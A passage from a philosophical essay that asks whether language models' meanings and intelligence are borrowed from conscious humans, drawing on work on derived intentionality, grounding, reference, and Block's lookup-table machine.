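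If Bourget and Kriegel are right and language models are not conscious, any meaning the models' words have comes from conscious minds. This suggests an argument for the origination claim.

1. An intelligent system needs internal states that are about the things it deals with.
2. Unless those states are conscious, they are about things only because of some conscious mind.
3. Therefore an intelligent system is either conscious itself or depends on a conscious mind.

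The argument would explain why the first intelligent beings had to be conscious, which the borrowing reply by itself does not.

The main objection to its second premise is that people have unconscious beliefs. Someone in dreamless sleep still believes that Peru is in South America, and the belief is about Peru. A common answer is that the belief gets its content from conscious thoughts, such as the one the sleeper would have if woken and asked. Searle later took a related position, that an unconscious state is truly mental only if it could in principle become conscious.

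This answer works less well for states that never become conscious. Many animals, from fish to humans, have nerve circuits that respond to left–right symmetry. Dennett cites Valentino Braitenberg's suggestion that the circuits evolved because little in nature looks symmetrical except an animal that is facing you. When a fish's circuit fires, the fish turns towards the pattern and gets ready to flee. The signal seems to mean something like "someone is looking at you", but it is hard to believe that this meaning comes from a conscious thought the fish might have about being watched.

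Kriegel answers that an unconscious state is about whatever an ideal interpreter would take it to be about. The interpreter does not have to exist, so a signal in a fish that lived before there were people could still have a meaning. But if an imaginary interpreter is enough, a system's states can be about things even though no conscious mind contributed to the system's development. The theory then no longer supports the origination claim that conscious minds had to help bring intelligence about.

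AlphaZero poses a problem for anyone who instead denies that the fish's signal is about anything, because its internal states guide its play and do not get their content from human text. If those states are about the game and AlphaZero is unconscious, the argument implies that a conscious mind supplied their content. Its designers might have done so by deciding which inputs stood for which pieces, but the program would play the same moves even if they had all forgotten those assignments. If the states are not about anything, a system can look ahead and win without aboutness, which casts doubt on the first premise. The premise might still be true of broad intelligence, but Bourget's and Kriegel's theories do not explain why breadth would matter.

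### Whether a language model's words mean anything

Some philosophers and cognitive scientists think that language models' meanings are borrowed, for reasons that have little to do with consciousness. In *Language writ large*, a 2025 paper written as a dialogue with ChatGPT, Harnad argues that the models lack grounding, a direct connection between words and the things they refer to. If you know what horses and stripes are, you can learn the word "zebra" from a description. But descriptions consist of more words, so you have to learn some words by seeing and handling things. Harnad therefore calls verbal grounding "parasitic" on sensorimotor grounding, which comes through the senses and movement, and says that ChatGPT has only the verbal kind.

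On this view, a language model's meanings depend on people who have bodies, but those people might not have needed experiences. Harnad treats the absence of feeling as a separate problem for ChatGPT. He discusses a stricter Turing test, in which a robot must be indistinguishable from a person in how it deals with the physical world as well as in conversation. If a robot passed, its words would be grounded, and he admits that nobody knows why it would need to feel anything to pass. If it could pass without feeling, words could be grounded without consciousness.

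Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that a word can have meaning without being connected to anything in the world. People understand "perpetual motion machine", although no such machine could exist. People would also accept that a country could have postage stamps made of clear glass, because they know how stamps relate to letters, payment and delivery. Piantadosi and Hill think that meaning consists mainly of relations like these, and that a model that has learned them has learned some of what the words mean. They say a model can learn these relations from text because human concepts produced the text, just as we can learn about gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced them. On this view, the meanings are part of how the model works, but they originally came from people.

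Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argued in 2023 that training can connect a model's internal states to the world. Grindrod (2024) describes their two conditions in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*. The state must be causally linked to what it is about, and the system's history must have given it a function that concerns the world. Text can provide the link, since our own connection with Aristotle also runs through texts. Predicting the next word does not seem to provide the function, because it concerns only words. But if people rate a model's answers for truth, and training makes true answers more likely, the model may acquire the function of getting the facts right.

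Grindrod is not persuaded. He points out that language models owe their impressive abilities mostly to pretraining, and thinks it would be odd if a fairly minor later stage made the difference between meaning something and meaning nothing. This objection is less convincing for newer models. DeepSeek-R1-Zero owed much of its skill at mathematics to reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for correct answers. Models of this kind also come closer to meeting Dretske's condition. But they learn mostly to get sums, programs and science questions right, which hardly explains how they could refer to Birmingham, Grindrod's example.

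Grindrod proposes using theories of what makes words meaningful instead of theories of what makes thoughts meaningful. According to Ruth Millikan, a word has a function that helps explain why people keep using it, and each use gets its meaning from that history of use, whatever is going on in the speaker's mind. An ant that happened to trace out a sentence while crawling over a beach would not have said anything, because its marks have no such history. But a language model's words do have one, because the model has learned from past uses when and why people choose them.

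Grindrod also adapts Gareth Evans's account of names, which distinguishes producers from consumers. Producers deal directly with the thing named and can add to what the community knows about it, while consumers rely on that shared information. Everyone alive today, for example, is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". Grindrod thinks that language models are consumers of every name they use. That makes them parasitic on people, but consumers still refer to things.

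In a 2024 paper, Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald ask whether language models are more like libraries or librarians. They first defend the comparison with libraries, arguing that even a new sentence can inherit its meaning from human writing. But they also raise a harder case, because a model can invent a name for something new and a library cannot. Suppose a model searching telescope data notices a faint star that is in no catalogue, calls it "Wren 3" and goes on to discuss it. Nobody has used the name before, so the model cannot have inherited what it refers to. Lederman and Mahowald say the case would be easy to explain if the model had beliefs, desires and intentions. On some theories, a system has these whenever assuming that it does explains its behaviour well, whether or not it is conscious.

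People who don't know that the star exists cannot have decided to call it "Wren 3". This is true even if the name is short for a description, such as "the star at these coordinates", whose words the model inherited. The description could explain how the name picks out the star, but not who gave the star that name. In Evans's terms, the model seems to have become a producer. Grindrod's description of language models as mere consumers therefore fits a model that works with scientific instruments less well than it fits a chatbot that only answers questions.

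*Understanding without Consciousness*, by Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi, allows that meaning may have originated in consciousness but argues that it does not continue to depend on it. The paper's example is the mathematical idea of a group, which came from the conscious work of Évariste Galois and other mathematicians. Once defined, groups turned out to have properties that nobody had put there on purpose. The paper also quotes the physicist Roger Penrose, who takes the opposite view that, as people ordinarily use the words, intelligence requires understanding and understanding requires awareness. This is the possession claim, that every intelligent system must itself be conscious. The example of groups will not persuade Penrose, because he can say that a system could work with groups without understanding them. But it does show that an idea can originate in consciousness and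 later be independent of it, much as the credit for a theorem about groups proved in 1980 belongs to the person who proved it rather than to Galois.

### Block's lookup table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could pass a Turing test of, say, an hour by looking up its replies. A large team of programmers first writes out every sensible conversation that could fit into that time. Each time the questioner types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that starts with everything said so far and prints the next line. Block judged that all the intelligence the machine showed would be its programmers'.

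Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, explain that Block was attacking the idea that intelligence is only a matter of behaviour. His imagined machine behaves like an intelligent person but gets its answers by looking them up. How it works matters more here than its history, because if an accident had filled its memory with the same conversations, there would be no programmers to credit, but the machine would be no more intelligent.

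Language models also retrieve some of their answers from memory, as a lookup table does. Neural networks have memorized random labels for millions of examples, where there was no rule to learn, and publishers suing OpenAI have documented models repeating long passages of their text. Millière and Buckner suggest treating the lookup table as the default explanation of a model's performance and testing whether the evidence refutes it.

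A language model cannot be a complete lookup table, because it is far too small. Suppose a questioner has only 1,000 sensible things to say at each turn. After ten turns, there are

1,000¹⁰ = 10³⁰

possible sequences of remarks, and the machine needs a stored reply for each. A network with a trillion weights has only 10¹² numbers in which to store everything it has learned. It has to use the same weights for many different conversations, so it must rely on what they have in common.

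But a system that relies on common features could still be rather stupid. It might find the stored question most like the new one and change a few words of the answer. Millière and Buckner argue that language models do more than this, because they can combine patterns flexibly to produce new text. The best evidence is more recent and comes from Astra. Its new proofs, and its moves in games whose rules it had to work out, can hardly have been stored answers. Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi similarly distinguish language models from Searle's room. They agree with Searle that the room does not understand Chinese, because its rulebook does not represent how meanings are related, but they think language models do represent this.

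A chess player may play the first fifteen moves of an opening from memory of a book, then have to think when the opponent does something unexpected. The book's author deserves credit for the opening but not for the moves that follow, even if the player learned all of their strategy from books. Block's verdict applies in the same way to a language model that repeats a stored answer, but when the model works out an answer, the people who wrote its training text are more like its teachers.

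### The two arguments point by point

The table sets out the main similarities and differences.

| | Derived intentionality | Borrowed intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| What the source provides | Meaning | Examples to learn from, or ready-made answers |
| Whether two identical systems could differ | Yes, on theories where meaning depends on history or use | No, if they face the same problems |
| What happens without the source | A map means nothing to anyone once nobody can read maps | A trained system keeps its skill |
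| Where the chain ends | With something that has original intentionality | With something that became intelligent without an intelligent source |
| Why that thing might have to be conscious | Perhaps only experience can be about something in its own right | Perhaps some learning is impossible without experience |

The second row shows the most important difference. When Dennett's vending machine was moved to Panama, the meaning of its state changed, but its ability to tell coins from slugs stayed the same. Suppose an accident on a planet without people produced an exact copy of a trained language model and a computer to run it. On Millikan's theory, the copy's words would mean nothing, because nobody had ever used them for anything. Piantadosi and Hill could say that the words meant the same as the original's, because the internal relations would be the same. Whichever theory is right, the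 copy would play a maze game as well as the original.

If the imaginary copy were intelligent and unconscious, it would also be a counterexample to the origination claim, since it would have arisen without any conscious source. Hardly anyone would take this seriously as a refutation, because such an accident is far too unlikely ever to happen. The claim therefore has to be about how intelligence could realistically arise, for example through natural selection or learning, and a theory of meaning cannot settle that.

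We often rely on meaning to decide whether a system has solved a problem. A model that prints "4" has answered the question "What is 2 + 2?" only because people use "4" to mean four. But this dependence is mostly a matter of notation, so it does not show that a system with only derived meanings can have only derived solutions. If people agreed to swap the symbols 4 and 5, someone could correct the model's answers by swapping the two symbols in them, without doing any arithmetic. Other solutions do not need a reader. What people took the DNA letters to mean had no effect on whether the viruses that King and colleagues built from Evo 2's designs infected bacteria.

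Skill also depends less than meaning does on its source continuing to exist. If everyone forgot mathematics, a language model could presumably still write proofs that a proof checker such as Lean would accept, and people might relearn the subject from it. An ordinary textbook could help them too, but it could not prove a new theorem. The comparison with ink on paper is therefore a poor guide to skill. The meaning of a printed sentence need not belong to the page in any useful sense, but a pupil's knowledge of algebra belongs to the pupil even though it came from a teacher.

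So the comparison does not help critics who say a language model's intelligence is not real because it comes from people. They can say this about stored answers, as Block did, but not about everything the model can do. Keshet may be right that the models' words have only derived meaning. That could be a good reason not to treat a model's promise as real, but it would not show that the model is bad at solving problems.

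The comparison is more useful to someone who accepts that the model is intelligent and asks how intelligence began. A consumer of the name "Aristotle" really refers to Aristotle, but consumers alone could not have started the practice of using that name. Similarly, a language model could be intelligent without showing that intelligence could begin with systems like it. The comparison still doesn't show that intelligence had to begin with conscious beings. That would follow if only conscious states had original intentionality, and if nothing could become intelligent until a being with such states existed. Bourget and Kriegel argue for the first condition. The second is about the order in which things can happen, and Kriegel's ideal interpreter doesn't support it.
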